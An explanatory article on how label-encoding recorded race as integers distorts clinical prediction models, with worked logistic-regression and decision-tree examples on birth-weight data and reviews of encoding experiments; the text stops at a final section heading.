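# Label encoding of race in clinical prediction models and its effects on fairness

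## How race becomes a number in clinical data

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of having or developing a condition or outcome, such as dying in intensive care or returning to hospital within a month. Most of these models do arithmetic on their inputs, so the inputs must be numbers. Age and blood pressure already are, but race is usually recorded as a word, and a developer who wants the model to use it must convert it to numbers, a step called encoding. The simplest method is label encoding, which replaces each category with an integer in a single column. This can make risk estimates wrong for particular racial groups, because a model that treats the integer as a quantity assumes an order and spacing that the groups do not have.

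Suppose a hospital codes race alphabetically for a prediction model, with Asian = 0, Black = 1, Hispanic = 2, Other = 3 and White = 4. The numbers are meant only as labels, but a model that multiplies the column by a single weight treats them as amounts. Race then changes a White patient's score by four times as much as a Black patient's, and doesn't change an Asian patient's score at all. The effect for Hispanic patients is exactly halfway between the effects for Asian and White patients, whatever their actual rate of illness.

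Hospitals commonly give extra attention to patients whose estimated risk is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 20%, a patient at 22% gets a visit from a specialist team and a patient at 18% does not, so an error of a few points can decide who is seen. *Noninvasive Real-Time Mortality Prediction in Intensive Care Units* (Jiang, Su et al., 2021) describes a model intended for this kind of use, trained on the records of 13,649 patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital to predict, hour by hour, whether a patient would die two hours later. The warning was meant to give staff time to prepare lifesaving interventions and families more time to make decisions.

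### Categories with and without an order

Whether an integer code does harm depends first on the type of variable. The categories of an ordinal variable, such as cancer stage, have a natural order, while those of a nominal variable, such as recorded race, do not. The two types can look identical in a data file. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), stores both as small integers. In its file for August 2021 to August 2023, the codes for adult education run from 1 (less than ninth grade) to 5 (college graduate or above), so a higher code means more schooling, even if the steps are not equal in size. The codes for race and Hispanic origin run from 1 (Mexican American) to 7 (other race, including multiracial), but their order has no meaning.

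Even the education column has a code, 9, that means "don't know", and eleven adults have it. A model that used the codes as quantities would rank those adults well above the college graduates.

### What recorded race is

Recorded race is a social classification. Either the patient chooses an option on a form or a staff member fills in the field in the medical record, and in both cases the form fixes the possible answers. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) uses the term "racial self-classification" for the race a person checks on an official form with constrained options, and treats it as only one meaning of "race". The paper quotes a complaint that this variation is "antithetical to the tenets of scientific research", which require consistent variables and mutually exclusive categories. According to the paper, standardising the list does not solve the problem,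 because researchers who adopt any list uncritically can come to treat its categories as natural kinds.

The race recorded for a person can depend heavily on the survey's coding rules, as it does in NHANES. The CDC assigns code 1 to every respondent who identifies as Mexican American, whatever other identities they report, and code 2 to other Hispanic respondents. It then sorts the remaining participants by race. A person who is both Black and Mexican American therefore appears in the column only as Mexican American.

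Lists of race categories also change over time. According to IPUMS NHIS, a research edition of the US National Health Interview Survey, the survey identified Korean, Vietnamese, Japanese and Hawaiian respondents separately from 1992 to 1995, then grouped them into broader "other" categories. It did not offer "Asian Indian" until 1997. The same person could therefore be categorized differently depending on the survey year.

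Hospital data are often less well documented than surveys. MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is among the most used in medical machine learning. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, found that its documentation labels the same variable "ethnicity" in one place and "race" in another. The variable is described only as demographic information that may change from one hospital stay to the next, so a researcher cannot tell from the documentation whether the patient or an admissions clerk supplied the answer.

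Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise* that the usual racial categories are centred on the United States and fit other places poorly, particularly Europe, where race categories are not in common use. They also argue that the categories erase people of mixed race and reinforce the idea that race is an essence. In the paper's plain-language summary, they recommend that machine learning developers replace categorical race variables with the traits that drive discrimination in a given setting, such as skin tone, facial features, spoken language or nationality. Developers would choose these traits together with the affected communities.

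This objection applies however race is encoded, because Doh and colleagues consider the categories themselves false. Label encoding only adds a false order to them. But nobody can measure a disparity between racial groups without recording the groups. In *An Extensive Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV*, Gupta, Gallamoza and colleagues (2022) used recorded ethnicity to break down the errors of a model that predicts death in hospital. They found that it flagged about 7% of the White patients who died and none of the African American patients who died. Their table gives no patient counts, and its rate of 100% for patients whose ethnicity staff were "unable to obtain" suggests that some groups contain very few deaths. The gap is therefore a reason to investigate more than a settled result.

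In a summary of research on how fairness researchers choose their categories, Abdu (2023) points out that whether anyone detects discrimination depends on how they define the categories. Merging groups can hide differences between them. However, the traits that Doh and colleagues prefer are mostly missing from existing records. Of these traits, only language is among the demographic variables that Barlas lists for a MIMIC-IV admission. For data that hospitals already hold, recorded race is a poor tool but often the only one available. Whether the model should receive race as an input is a separate dispute.

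### Four ways to encode the same patients

Label encoding also goes by the name of integer encoding, or ordinal encoding when the order is real. It has three main alternatives.

One-hot encoding turns a variable with *k* categories into *k* columns, one for each category. Each patient has a 1 in the column for their own category and a 0 in the others. Dummy encoding is one-hot encoding with one column left out. The category without a column becomes the reference group, and the coefficient for each other category is its difference from that group. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of the patients in it. Developers often pull that average towards the average for all patients, to keep a few patients from giving a small group an extreme value.

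The table applies all four encodings to the same five patients. The columns of zeros and ones follow the order Asian, Black, Hispanic, Other, White, and the dummy version leaves out White. The values for target encoding are invented death rates.

| Patient | Recorded race | Label | One-hot | Dummy (reference: White) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asian | 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0.08 |
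| B | Black | 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0.11 |
| C | Hispanic | 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0.07 |
| D | Other | 3 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 0.10 |
| E | White | 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0.09 |

In the label column, patient E is four units from patient A and one unit from patient D. In the one-hot columns, any two of the five patients differ in exactly two places, so all the groups are equally far apart. Target encoding also orders the groups, but it does so by patient outcomes. Here the order is Hispanic, Asian, White, Other, Black, which is very different from the label order.

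### How the integers arrive

Often no one on the project decides to use label encoding, because the data file already codes race as numbers. NHANES, for example, has two such columns. The older one, RIDRETH1, uses codes 1 to 5 and includes Asian participants in code 5, "other race". The newer one, RIDRETH3, gives non-Hispanic Asian participants code 6 and the remaining "other" group code 7, and leaves 5 unused. The same 681 Asian participants are coded 5 in one column and 6 in the other. Skipping 5 also puts 

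Black participants (4) and Asian participants (6) two apart, while all other neighbouring categories are one apart. This gap is harmless to someone who looks up the codes, but a model that treats RIDRETH3 as a quantity will use it as if it were information.

Another survey can number the same groups differently. In Add Health, a US study that has followed adolescents into adulthood, the code list *White, Black, African American, Hispanic* gives White the code 1, Black 2, Hispanic 3 and Asian 8. NHANES codes White as 3. The distance between White and Asian participants is therefore seven in Add Health and three in NHANES (two with the older NHANES column), and none of these distances measures a difference between the people.

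Developers can also produce the integers deliberately, with an encoding tool. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, has two that number categories. The first, *LabelEncoder*, is meant only for outcomes. According to its documentation, it should be applied to the target values "and not the input X", meaning the columns from which the model predicts. For those columns the library has *OrdinalEncoder*, which turns each variable into a single column of integers starting from 0. It sorts the category names alphabetically unless the user supplies an order. In the documentation's example, Female therefore becomes 0 and Male becomes 1, even though the first person in the data is male. The same sorting produces the list from Asian to White at the start of the hospital example. If the hospital wrote "African American" instead of "Black", Black patients would move from 1 to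 0 and Asian patients from 0 to 1.

A developer who has misused scikit-learn's LabelEncoder on a race column gains nothing by switching to OrdinalEncoder, the officially correct tool for inputs, because both produce the same integers. The developer needs a different encoding, and the OrdinalEncoder documentation links to the library's one-hot and target encoders. The confusion may have arisen partly because LabelEncoder dates from version 0.12, while OrdinalEncoder was only added in version 0.20.

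Teaching material can pass this habit on. UCSB Library's *Data preparation*, a lesson last updated in January 2025, prepares the records of 235 intensive-care patients for logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. It correctly encodes the outcome, alive or expired, as 0 or 1. It then encodes gender "in the same way", but gender has three values in this dataset, so Female becomes 0, Male 1 and Unknown 2. Only one patient has the value Unknown, and that patient died. The lesson later rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, which preserves the false spacing. If that patient falls in the training data, men end up at 0.5, halfway between women and Unknown. The lesson introduces one-hot encoding as "another popular encoding" but does not cover when a three-valued variable needs it.

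Published clinical models contain the same step. Jiang and colleagues applied LabelEncoder to the categorical inputs of their mortality model, against the library's advice. They give gender and positive or negative status as examples. Label encoding is harmless for variables with two categories, because a single column of zeros and ones is already dummy encoding. With three or more categories, the numbers can impose a wrong order or uneven spacing.

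*Beyond images* (Aksoy, Sharoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that drafts chest X-ray reports by combining the images with patient data from the Boston hospital. The data include ethnicity in nine groups: White, African American, Hispanic/Latino, Black, Asian, White/European, Russian, Other and Unknown. The groups overlap, since "African American" and "Black" are separate entries and a Russian patient could fit three of them. The researchers mapped the groups to integers, then converted the integers into nine columns of zeros and ones before the data entered the network. The second step appears in an equation further on in the paper, and a reader who missed it would think the model treated ethnicity as a quantity. The researchers did enter the triage score as a quantity, but that score, an integer from 1 to 5, has a real order.

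The error appears in the example involving gender but not in the one involving race. A race column could easily be mishandled in the same way, but these examples don't show how often that happens. Methods sections are a weak guide to the frequency because the error depends on how a model uses the numbers after they are assigned, and a paper may leave that out. If Aksoy and colleagues had omitted one equation, their model would have looked like a clear case of the error.

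## What a regression model does with race codes

Logistic regression shows most plainly what an integer code does to a prediction, because the whole calculation fits on one line. The model adds up its terms on the log-odds scale. If a patient's risk is *p*, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a risk of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a risk of 20% has log-odds of about −1.39. With a race code as the only input, the model is:

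log-odds = *a* + *b* × code

Fitting the model means choosing the intercept *a* and coefficient *b* that best match the training data. All groups share the same *a* and *b*, and only the code differs between them.

### One coefficient for every group

The hospital coding runs alphabetically from Asian = 0 to White = 4, so the model gives Asian patients log-odds of *a*, Black patients *a* + *b*, Hispanic patients *a* + 2*b*, and so on up to *a* + 4*b* for White patients. Predicted risk must therefore follow the order of the codes, rising from Asian to White if *b* is positive and falling if it is negative. Each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, *e* to the power *b*. No group in the middle can have the highest or lowest predicted risk, so if Black patients actually die most often, no choice of *a* and *b* can reproduce that.

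With Asian patients as the reference group, dummy encoding avoids these assumptions by giving each of the other four groups its own coefficient, which can take any value. Label encoding is the same model with those four coefficients constrained to equal *b*, 2*b*, 3*b* and 4*b*.

Lemeshow and Hosmer (1984), in *Estimating Odds Ratios with Categorically Scaled Covariates in Multiple Logistic Regression Analysis*, wrote that the appropriate way to include a variable with *K* categories is to construct *K* − 1 "design variables", their term for columns such as those of dummy encoding. They also described a coding that tests for a straight-line trend across the categories, but restricted it to variables that are at least ordinal, "with categories in some sense equally spaced". A single integer code assumes that kind of trend.

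Equal spacing can be wrong even when the categories have a real order. The example in the same paper uses 540 intensive-care patients at Baystate Medical Center in Springfield, Massachusetts, with mechanical ventilation coded 1 to 3 by its length and type. When each level had its own coefficient, the log-odds of dying in hospital rose by 0.96 from level 1 to level 2 and by 0.59 from level 2 to level 3. Treating the code as a single numeric variable would have forced the two increases to be equal.

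The same two statisticians wrote a widely used textbook, *Applied Logistic Regression*. Its second chapter, *The Multiple Logistic Regression Model*, first assumes that every input is at least "interval scaled", meaning that equal differences between the numbers stand for equal differences in what is measured. It then introduces design variables for nominal inputs, which don't meet that condition. The textbook's example is race. UCLA's *Applied Logistic Regression, Second Edition by Hosmer and Lemeshow* reproduces this example, which uses dummy encoding with White mothers as the reference group.

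A developer who enters the code as a quantity anyway is also choosing one numbering out of many, with no medical reason to prefer the model it produces. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign the codes 0 to 4 to five categories. Reversing a numbering flips the sign of *b* and adjusts *a* but leaves the predictions the same, so the 120 numberings give 60 different models. The nine ethnicity groups in the chest X-ray data of Aksoy and colleagues would give 181,440 different models.

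### What fitting guarantees for each group

Encoding affects fairness through the way the model's coefficients are estimated. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood, which is the sum of ln *p* for every patient who has the outcome and ln(1 − *p*) for every patient who does not, where *p* is the patient's predicted probability of the outcome.

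If one patient's log-odds go up by a tiny amount, the log-likelihood changes by (*y* − *p*) times that amount. Raising the coefficient of an input column *x* moves each patient's log-odds in proportion to that patient's value of *x*. At the maximum, no small change in any coefficient can improve the total, so for every column *x*:

sum over all patients of *x* × (*y* − *p*) = 0

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for machine learning and insurance work, gives this condition and two of its consequences. The intercept acts as a column of ones, so *y* − *p* must sum to zero over the whole training set, which means the model predicts as many outcomes as occurred. With dummy encoding, the same balance holds within every category.

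Average predicted risk equals the observed outcome rate in each racial group of the training data, even when the model also uses age, blood pressure and other inputs. Only Black patients have a 1 in the column for Black patients, so that column's equation requires the sum of *y* − *p* (observed outcome minus predicted risk) over Black patients to be zero. The same is true of every other group with a column. The reference group has no column, but its sum must also be zero because the sum over all patients is zero and so is the sum for each of the other groups.

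The guarantee depends on the log-odds scale. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves the overall version for a broad family of regression models, provided that the model uses its "canonical link", which for yes-or-no outcomes is the log-odds. With other links, the balance generally fails. The guarantee also depends on fitting the model without regularisation, because regularisation changes the equations.

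A single race code supplies far less. It gives one equation for the intercept and one for the code. Let *D* be the number of observed outcomes in a group minus the number that the model predicts. For the five hospital groups, the two equations are:

*D*(Asian) + *D*(Black) + *D*(Hispanic) + *D*(Other) + *D*(White) = 0

*D*(Black) + 2 × *D*(Hispanic) + 3 × *D*(Other) + 4 × *D*(White) = 0

Two equations are not enough to ensure that the errors for all five groups are zero. Suppose the model predicts 10 deaths too few among Black patients, 20 too many among Hispanic patients and 10 too few among patients in the "Other" group, and is right about the remaining groups. The first sum is 10 − 20 + 10 = 0 and the second is 10 − 40 + 30 = 0, so both conditions hold. The groups' errors cancel, and the total number of predicted deaths matches the actual total. Adding age or blood pressure to the model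 adds an equation for each, but neither equation refers to a racial group.

Developers who never think about fairness may therefore get a form of it from dummy encoding and lose it with label encoding. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, reached a related result for machine learning in general. They studied calibration within groups, a stricter condition than matching averages, under which patients with the same predicted risk have the same outcome rate whatever their group. They showed that, under reasonable conditions, a model's departure from calibration is limited by its excess risk, meaning how much worse its predictions are than the best possible ones. Ordinary training that comes close to the best possible predictions therefore also comes close to calibration within groups, even if no one aims for it.

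When a logistic model treats the race code as a quantity and the true risks don't follow the numbering, it may be unable to reach the best predictions, however many patients it learns from, so the limit on its group errors need not shrink towards zero. The balance that dummy encoding provides is also only one of several kinds of fairness. Liu and colleagues found that getting closer to the best predictions improves calibration but violates two other standard fairness criteria more strongly.

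### The same 189 births under three numberings

A small dataset from Hosmer and Lemeshow's textbook shows how large these errors can be. R Documentation's *Risk Factors Associated with Low Infant Birth Weight* describes the copy in the statistics program R as covering 189 births at Baystate Medical Center in 1986. The outcome is a birth weight below 2.5 kg, and the mother's race is coded 1 for White, 2 for Black and 3 for other. The University of Toronto's *Low Birth Weight Study*, a worked analysis of the data, reports that 23 of 96 White mothers (24%), 11 of 26 Black mothers (42%) and 25 of 67 mothers of other races (37%) had a low-weight baby.

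Black mothers have the highest rate but the middle code, and a single coefficient can't reproduce that pattern. Fitting the model to the codes gives log-odds = −1.40 + 0.32 × code. The estimated risks are about 25% for White mothers, 32% for Black mothers and 39% for the others. The model therefore puts the two higher-risk groups in the wrong order and underestimates the risk for Black mothers by ten percentage points.

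Three categories can be numbered in six ways, which produce three different models. The second model uses alphabetical order, with Black = 0, Other = 1 and White = 2. The third also uses alphabetical order, but for a file that labels White mothers "Caucasian", which puts them in the middle.

| Encoding | White | Black | Other | Evidence that race matters (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy encoding (equals the observed rates) | 24% | 42% | 37% | 0.08 |
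| White 1, Black 2, Other 3 | 25% | 32% | 39% | 0.06 |
| Black 0, Other 1, White 2 | 25% | 46% | 35% | 0.03 |
| Black 0, Caucasian 1, Other 2 | 31% | 30% | 32% | 0.78 |

With the rest of each mother's record unchanged, replacing the original race codes with alphabetical ones raises the estimate for Black mothers from 32% to 46%, above a 40% threshold. Changing the label "White" to "Caucasian" then lowers the estimate to 30%.

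The alphabetical model does best of the three because alphabetical order happens to put the "other" group in the middle, which matches the order of the observed rates. Its remaining errors arise because it must use equal steps between adjacent groups. In the Toronto analysis, which uses dummy encoding, the log-odds rise by 0.64 from White to other mothers and by 0.21 from other to Black mothers. The alphabetical model uses 0.47 for both steps, so its predictions are too low for the middle group and too high for Black mothers.

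The fitting equations explain the pattern of errors in all three models. With three consecutive codes, they force the first and last groups to have equal values of *D*, and the middle group to have a value twice as large with the opposite sign. Under the original codes, the model predicts 8.3 low-weight births among Black mothers, 2.7 fewer than the 11 that occurred, and about 1.35 too many in each of the other groups. The shortfall is ten percentage points for the 26 Black mothers, while the excess is little more than one point for the 96 White mothers. A small group that gets the middle code can therefore have a very wrong estimate while the estimates for larger groups are barely affected. All three models predict exactly 59 low-weight births in total, the number that occurred, so checking only the overall rate would not reveal these errors.

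The numbering can also change whether researchers find an association between race and low birth weight, as the p-values in the last column of the table show. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if race had no relation to the outcome, and researchers often treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a relation. The p-value is 0.08 with dummy encoding and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.78 with the three numberings, so only the second numbering gives a value below 0.05.

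These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of anyone's medical risk. *Low Birth Weight study data*, which documents another copy of the dataset, notes that the values differ from the real ones to protect patients' confidentiality. The sample is also small. With 11 low-weight births among 26 Black mothers, a 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from roughly 26% to 61%, and the estimates from all three numberings fall inside it.

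A model with a single race code has fewer coefficients than one with dummy variables, so it is less likely to fit noise. But the single code steadies the estimate for Black mothers by pulling it towards values set by the numbering, and there is no reason to think those values are closer to the truth. A standard test comparing dummy encoding with the original codes gives a p-value of 0.23, so a developer who relied on it would keep the simpler model. However, the test has little power because the data include only 26 Black mothers. More data would reduce the noise but would not correct the error caused by the numbering. With a thousand times as many births in the same proportions, the original codes would still give Black mothers a predicted risk of 32%, against an observed 42%.

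Race is the only input in these models, and a real model would have more. Adding inputs does not make the original codes correct for this dataset. If they were correct, the coefficient for other mothers, measured against White mothers, would be twice the coefficient for Black mothers. With race alone, the dummy coefficients are 0.84 for Black mothers and 0.64 for other mothers. They are 1.08 and 0.48 in the UCLA version of the textbook's model, which adds the mother's weight, and 1.26 and 0.86 in the Toronto analysis, which also adds smoking, earlier premature labour and hypertension. The coefficient for Black mothers is larger in all three models, though in the last one the gap between the two groups is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.47).

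*Comparisons of Encoding Techniques for Categorical Features in Linear Regression Models* (Sun, Cai and Liu, 2022) reports similar results from simulated data, where researchers know the true relationship. In its simulations, label encoding missed the true predictors of a yes-or-no outcome, with accuracy of around 50%.

### Standardising the codes

Some researchers who know about the false order believe that a later step in data preparation, usually standardisation, corrects it. Standardisation subtracts a column's mean from each value and divides the result by the column's standard deviation. In *The adaptive engagement framework*, Shahbazi, Behtaji and colleagues (2026) label-encoded job, marital status and other attributes of 45,211 bank customers. They acknowledged that the integers may imply an order that does not exist, but justified keeping them partly on the grounds that standardisation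 "mitigates the scale-related effects of arbitrary integer assignments".

Standardisation stops a column with codes up to 11 from outweighing a column with codes up to 2 just because its numbers are bigger. It does not change the order or relative spacing of the codes, which are the actual problem. In the birth-weight data, the codes 1, 2 and 3 become about −0.92, 0.17 and 1.26. The code for Black mothers is still in the middle, and the two steps are still equal, at 1.09 each.

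For an unpenalised logistic regression, standardisation changes nothing at all. If *m* is the mean of the codes and *s* their standard deviation, the standardised code is *z* = (code − *m*)/*s*, and

*a* + *b* × code = (*a* + *b* × *m*) + (*b* × *s*) × *z*

The right-hand side is still an intercept plus a coefficient times the input. Fitting the model therefore gives a different intercept and coefficient, but the same risk for every mother as before. Rescaling the codes to the range from 0 to 1, as the UCSB lesson does, also leaves every mother's risk unchanged.

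### Variables with two categories

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing harm where there is none. Bogdanovic, Eftimov and Simjanoska (2022), in *In-depth insights into Alzheimer's disease by using explainable machine learning approach*, used one-hot encoding for gender, which their data recorded as male or female, to treat the two equally. They argued that coding male as 1 and female as 0 "would lead to increase the weight of Male compared to that of Female".

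A 0/1 column is already dummy encoding and gives neither category more weight. If women are coded 0 and men 1, women get log-odds of *a* and men get *a* + *b*. Since *b* can be positive, negative or zero, the model can match any pair of risks. Swapping the codes changes the intercept to *a* + *b* and the coefficient to −*b*, without changing either risk. According to *Models with Nominal and Ordinal Effects* (2025), part of the manual for the statistics package JMP, a single indicator column represents a variable with two levels. Bogdanovic and colleagues added a second gender column, which did no harm but added no information, as they found its correlation with the first was exactly −1.

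The choice of codes affects how the coefficient should be read. Lemeshow and Hosmer coded long coma in their intensive-care data in two ways. The coefficient was 2.86 with codes of 0 and 1, and half that, 1.43, with codes of −1 and 1, because the second pair is twice as far apart. Both results mean that the odds of death were about 17 times as high for patients in a long coma. A reader who assumed the 1.43 came from 0/1 coding would report odds only about 4 times as high. Lemeshow and Hosmer wrote that many users of one statistics program were making this kind of error.

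## What decision trees and neural networks do with race codes

A common defence of label encoding is that it harms only models that multiply the code by a coefficient, so models built from decision trees are safe. In *Integrating Clinical and Transcriptomic Profiles Associated with Vitamin D*, Senthilkumar, Pitchaimuthu and colleagues (2025) label-encoded symptoms, comorbidities, treatment type, diet, habits and cancer stage for 738 patients with cervical cancer. They defended the method as suited to tree-based models, "where numerical encoding magnitude does not affect model performance". Race is not among the variables they list, but the same argument would apply to it.

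The spacing between race codes does not affect a decision tree. A tree splits on whether a code is above or below a threshold, so the codes 1, 2 and 3 give the same tree as 1, 50 and 51. For the same reason, the unused code 5 in the newer NHANES race column makes no difference. But the order of the codes still affects which groups a threshold can separate, and for race the order is as arbitrary as the spacing.

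The defence doesn't cover the whole study, because Senthilkumar and colleagues also used the codes in a logistic regression. They ranked predictors partly by the size of their logistic coefficients, and treatment type ranked among the influential ones, even though its coefficient depends on the arbitrary numbering of 11 treatments.

### How a tree divides five groups

A decision tree passes each patient through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether age is below 65. Patients who reach the same endpoint, called a leaf, get the same predicted risk, which is the outcome rate among the training patients in that leaf. Developers usually combine many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on random samples of the data, while gradient boosting adds up small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it.

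In a decision tree, a test on a numeric column is a cut between two values. The hospital codes, from Asian = 0 to White = 4, allow four cuts, each separating the lower codes from the higher ones. Without the false order, a test could send any combination of groups left and the rest right. There are 2^(*k* − 1) − 1 ways to divide *k* categories into two non-empty sets, so five groups allow 15 divisions. Label encoding makes 11 of them impossible in a single step.

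Training software tries the available cuts and keeps the one that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are on each side. One widely used measure is the Gini index. For patients with outcome rate *p* it equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), and a cut reduces it by

2 × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares of patients on the two sides and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their outcome rates. A good cut therefore produces two large sets of patients with very different rates.

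For a yes-or-no outcome, software can find the best of the 15 divisions by sorting the groups by outcome rate and trying only the four cuts in that order. This works because minimising Gini impurity is the same as minimising the sum, over all patients, of the squared difference between the patient's outcome (0 or 1) and the rate on that patient's side. Suppose the rates are 8% on the left and 12% on the right, and a group with a rate of 11% is on the left. Moving that group to the right lowers the sum, because 11% is closer to 12%, and recalculating the two rates afterwards can only lower it further. The best division therefore puts all the groups below some rate on one side and all those above it on the other. The result goes back to a 1958 paper by Walter Fisher.

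Alphabetical order can be very different from the order of the outcome rates. In the earlier table of encodings, the invented death rates rise from Hispanic (7%) through Asian (8%), White (9%) and Other (10%) to Black (11%). A single cut on the alphabetical codes cannot reproduce any of the four possible cuts in that order. If the groups are equal in size, the best cut on the codes separates Asian patients from everyone else, and it reduces impurity only a sixth as much as the best division of the groups.

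### When further cuts repair the order

A tree can still divide the groups in any way by making more than one cut. To isolate Black patients (code 1), it needs one cut between 0 and 1 and another between 1 and 2. Isolating Asian or White patients takes only one cut, because their codes are at the ends of the numbering. Once four cuts have separated all five groups, the numbering no longer matters.

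Data on the 189 births at Baystate Medical Center show both the problem and the fix. The table gives the risks of low birth weight that a decision tree would estimate from the mother's race alone.

| Numbering | Cuts | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 1, Black 2, Other 3 | One | 24% | 39% | 39% |
| Black 0, Other 1, White 2 | One | 24% | 39% | 39% |
| Black 0, Caucasian 1, Other 2 | One | 28% | 28% | 37% |
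| Any of the three | Two | 24% | 42% | 37% |

A tree with two cuts reproduces the observed rates under every numbering, which the logistic model could not do under any of them. With only one cut, changing the label "White" to "Caucasian" means the tree can no longer separate White mothers from the rest, which was the most useful division. The best remaining cut groups Black and White mothers together and predicts 28% for both, fourteen points below the observed rate for Black mothers.

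A real tree may never make the second cut. Training usually picks one cut at a time from all the inputs, including race, age and blood pressure. Under the "Caucasian" numbering, the best first cut on race reduces impurity by 0.004, compared with 0.011 under the other two numberings. Training is then more likely to pick another input, and the tree may not use race at all. Developers also limit a tree's depth, the number of cuts in a row, to prevent overfitting. In a tree three cuts deep, isolating a middle group takes two cuts and leaves one for everything else about those patients.

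Minimum leaf sizes can make label encoding worse for small groups. LightGBM, a gradient-boosting library, requires about 20 patients in each leaf by default. Suppose the training data contain 12 Asian patients coded 0, 60 Black patients coded 1, and many patients with higher codes. LightGBM can't split between codes 0 and 1 because that would leave only 12 patients on one side. Black patients therefore never get a leaf without the Asian patients, even though their group is three times the minimum size. The Asian patients can get an estimate based mostly on Black patients, whether or not the two groups have similar outcomes. A tree that could divide the groups freely could separate Black patients in one split and put the Asian patients with a group whose outcomes were closer to theirs.

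Gradient boosting is less limited because it adds up many trees. Each cut adds its own step to the total, so even trees with a single cut can give five groups five unrelated risks if together they use all four cuts between the race codes. But if the relationship between race and risk varies with age, the model needs deeper trees.

### What the experiments found

Wright and König (2019), in *Splitting on categorical predictors in random forests*, ran the basic experiment. They compared five treatments of an unordered variable:

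- trying every two-way division
- sorting the categories by outcome at every split
- sorting them once, before growing the forest
- dummy encoding
- ignoring the lack of order, which amounts to label encoding.

The simulated datasets had four inputs and 50, 100 or 200 training cases. In one design, each input was a digit from 0 to 9, and only whether it was odd or even affected the outcome. Numerical order is about as unhelpful as possible in this design, because neighbouring digits always differ in parity. With 100 training cases and 16 possible outcomes, forests that treated the digits as ordered misclassified a median of 83% of the test cases, compared with 3% for forests that sorted the categories once. Random guessing among 16 equally common outcomes would be wrong 94% of the time.

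Race codes can produce the same pattern as the digits, though the digits are an extreme case. With the invented death rates, the two groups at highest risk have codes 1 and 3, and the other three groups have codes 0, 2 and 4.

The differences were smaller for yes-or-no outcomes, which clinical models usually predict. Treating the categories as ordered still did worse on the digits and on a design whose ten categories had no hidden order. The remaining design used a genetic variant that a person carries in zero, one or two copies, and only carrying one copy had an effect. All five ways of handling the categories did about equally well on that design, which makes sense because a tree needs only two splits to isolate the middle of three codes.

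Across the simulations and six real datasets, treating unordered categories as ordered performed worst overall, but the evidence from real patients is weak. Among 500 people with or without rheumatoid arthritis, it gave more errors than sorting the categories, though the difference from trying every division of them was not statistically significant. For predicting the survival of 478 Australian AIDS patients, all five methods performed about equally. The significant differences came from datasets on DNA sequences, cars and a mechanical control system. None of the datasets had race as an input, and Wright and König did not measure errors separately for groups of people.

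Trees in a classification forest typically grow until each leaf contains only one outcome, so depth limits don't explain these results. Extra cuts still have a drawback, because each one leaves fewer cases for the cuts below it. In a multiclass simulation, trees that treated unordered categories as ordered were about twice as large as trees that used sorted categories.

Nodes deep in a tree also contain few categories. In the simulations, the average node at a depth of ten or more had cases from only two or three. If a new patient from a missing group reaches such a node, the training cases there give no information about which way that patient should go. With integer codes, the patient follows the groups with neighbouring codes, so a Black patient may follow the Asian or Hispanic patients. If the software has sorted the groups by outcome beforehand, the patient follows groups with similar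 outcome rates. Wright and König suggest this may be why, in the digit simulation, sorting once beat even a search of every division.

Boosted trees give the defence its best support. Poslavskaya and Korolev (2023), in *Encoding categorical data*, tested five encodings on 47 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and 36 with more than two possible outcomes. For the yes-or-no outcomes, they measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random case with the outcome a higher risk than a random case without it. In linear models, label encoding lowered the AUC by 0.019 compared with target encoding (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.034). In XGBoost, a gradient-boosting library, the estimated loss was 0.001, with an interval that included zero. The choice of encoding made no significant difference to XGBoost on the other 36 datasets either.

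These are averages over datasets from many fields, and AUC measures the ranking of all cases together, so a wrong estimate for a group that makes up 3% of patients would barely change the AUC. The defence is partly right, because label encoding probably reduces overall accuracy only slightly in a boosted model with plenty of data. But it can still produce a wrong estimate for a small group with a middle code, especially in shallow trees, and the experiments above were not designed to detect that.

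In *Enhancing Model Generalizability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (*JMIR Medical Informatics*, April 2026), Chuang, Wu and colleagues compared one-hot encoding, target encoding and frequency encoding, which replaces each category with its share of the patients. They did not test label encoding. They predicted major cardiovascular events in 412 dialysis patients and repeated the procedure on a 2015 health survey. In the dialysis data, one-hot encoding had an average AUC of 0.78, while target encoding and frequency encoding each averaged 0.67.

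The advantage of one-hot encoding depended on how the researchers balanced the numbers of patients with and without an event. SMOTE creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones. With SMOTE, the boosting library CatBoost reached an AUC of 0.74 with one-hot encoding, about 0.62 with target encoding and about 0.61 with frequency encoding. ROSE draws artificial patients from the area around each real one. With ROSE, the AUCs were 0.93 for one-hot, 0.90 for target and 0.91 for frequency encoding, and did not differ significantly (p ≥ 0.67). The dataset is small, and the confidence interval for the best model ran from 0.79 to 1.00.

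Frequency encoding would rank racial groups by size, which has no more medical meaning than alphabetical order, and would make two groups of the same size indistinguishable. Chuang and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as free of any artificial order.

### Neural networks and nearest neighbours

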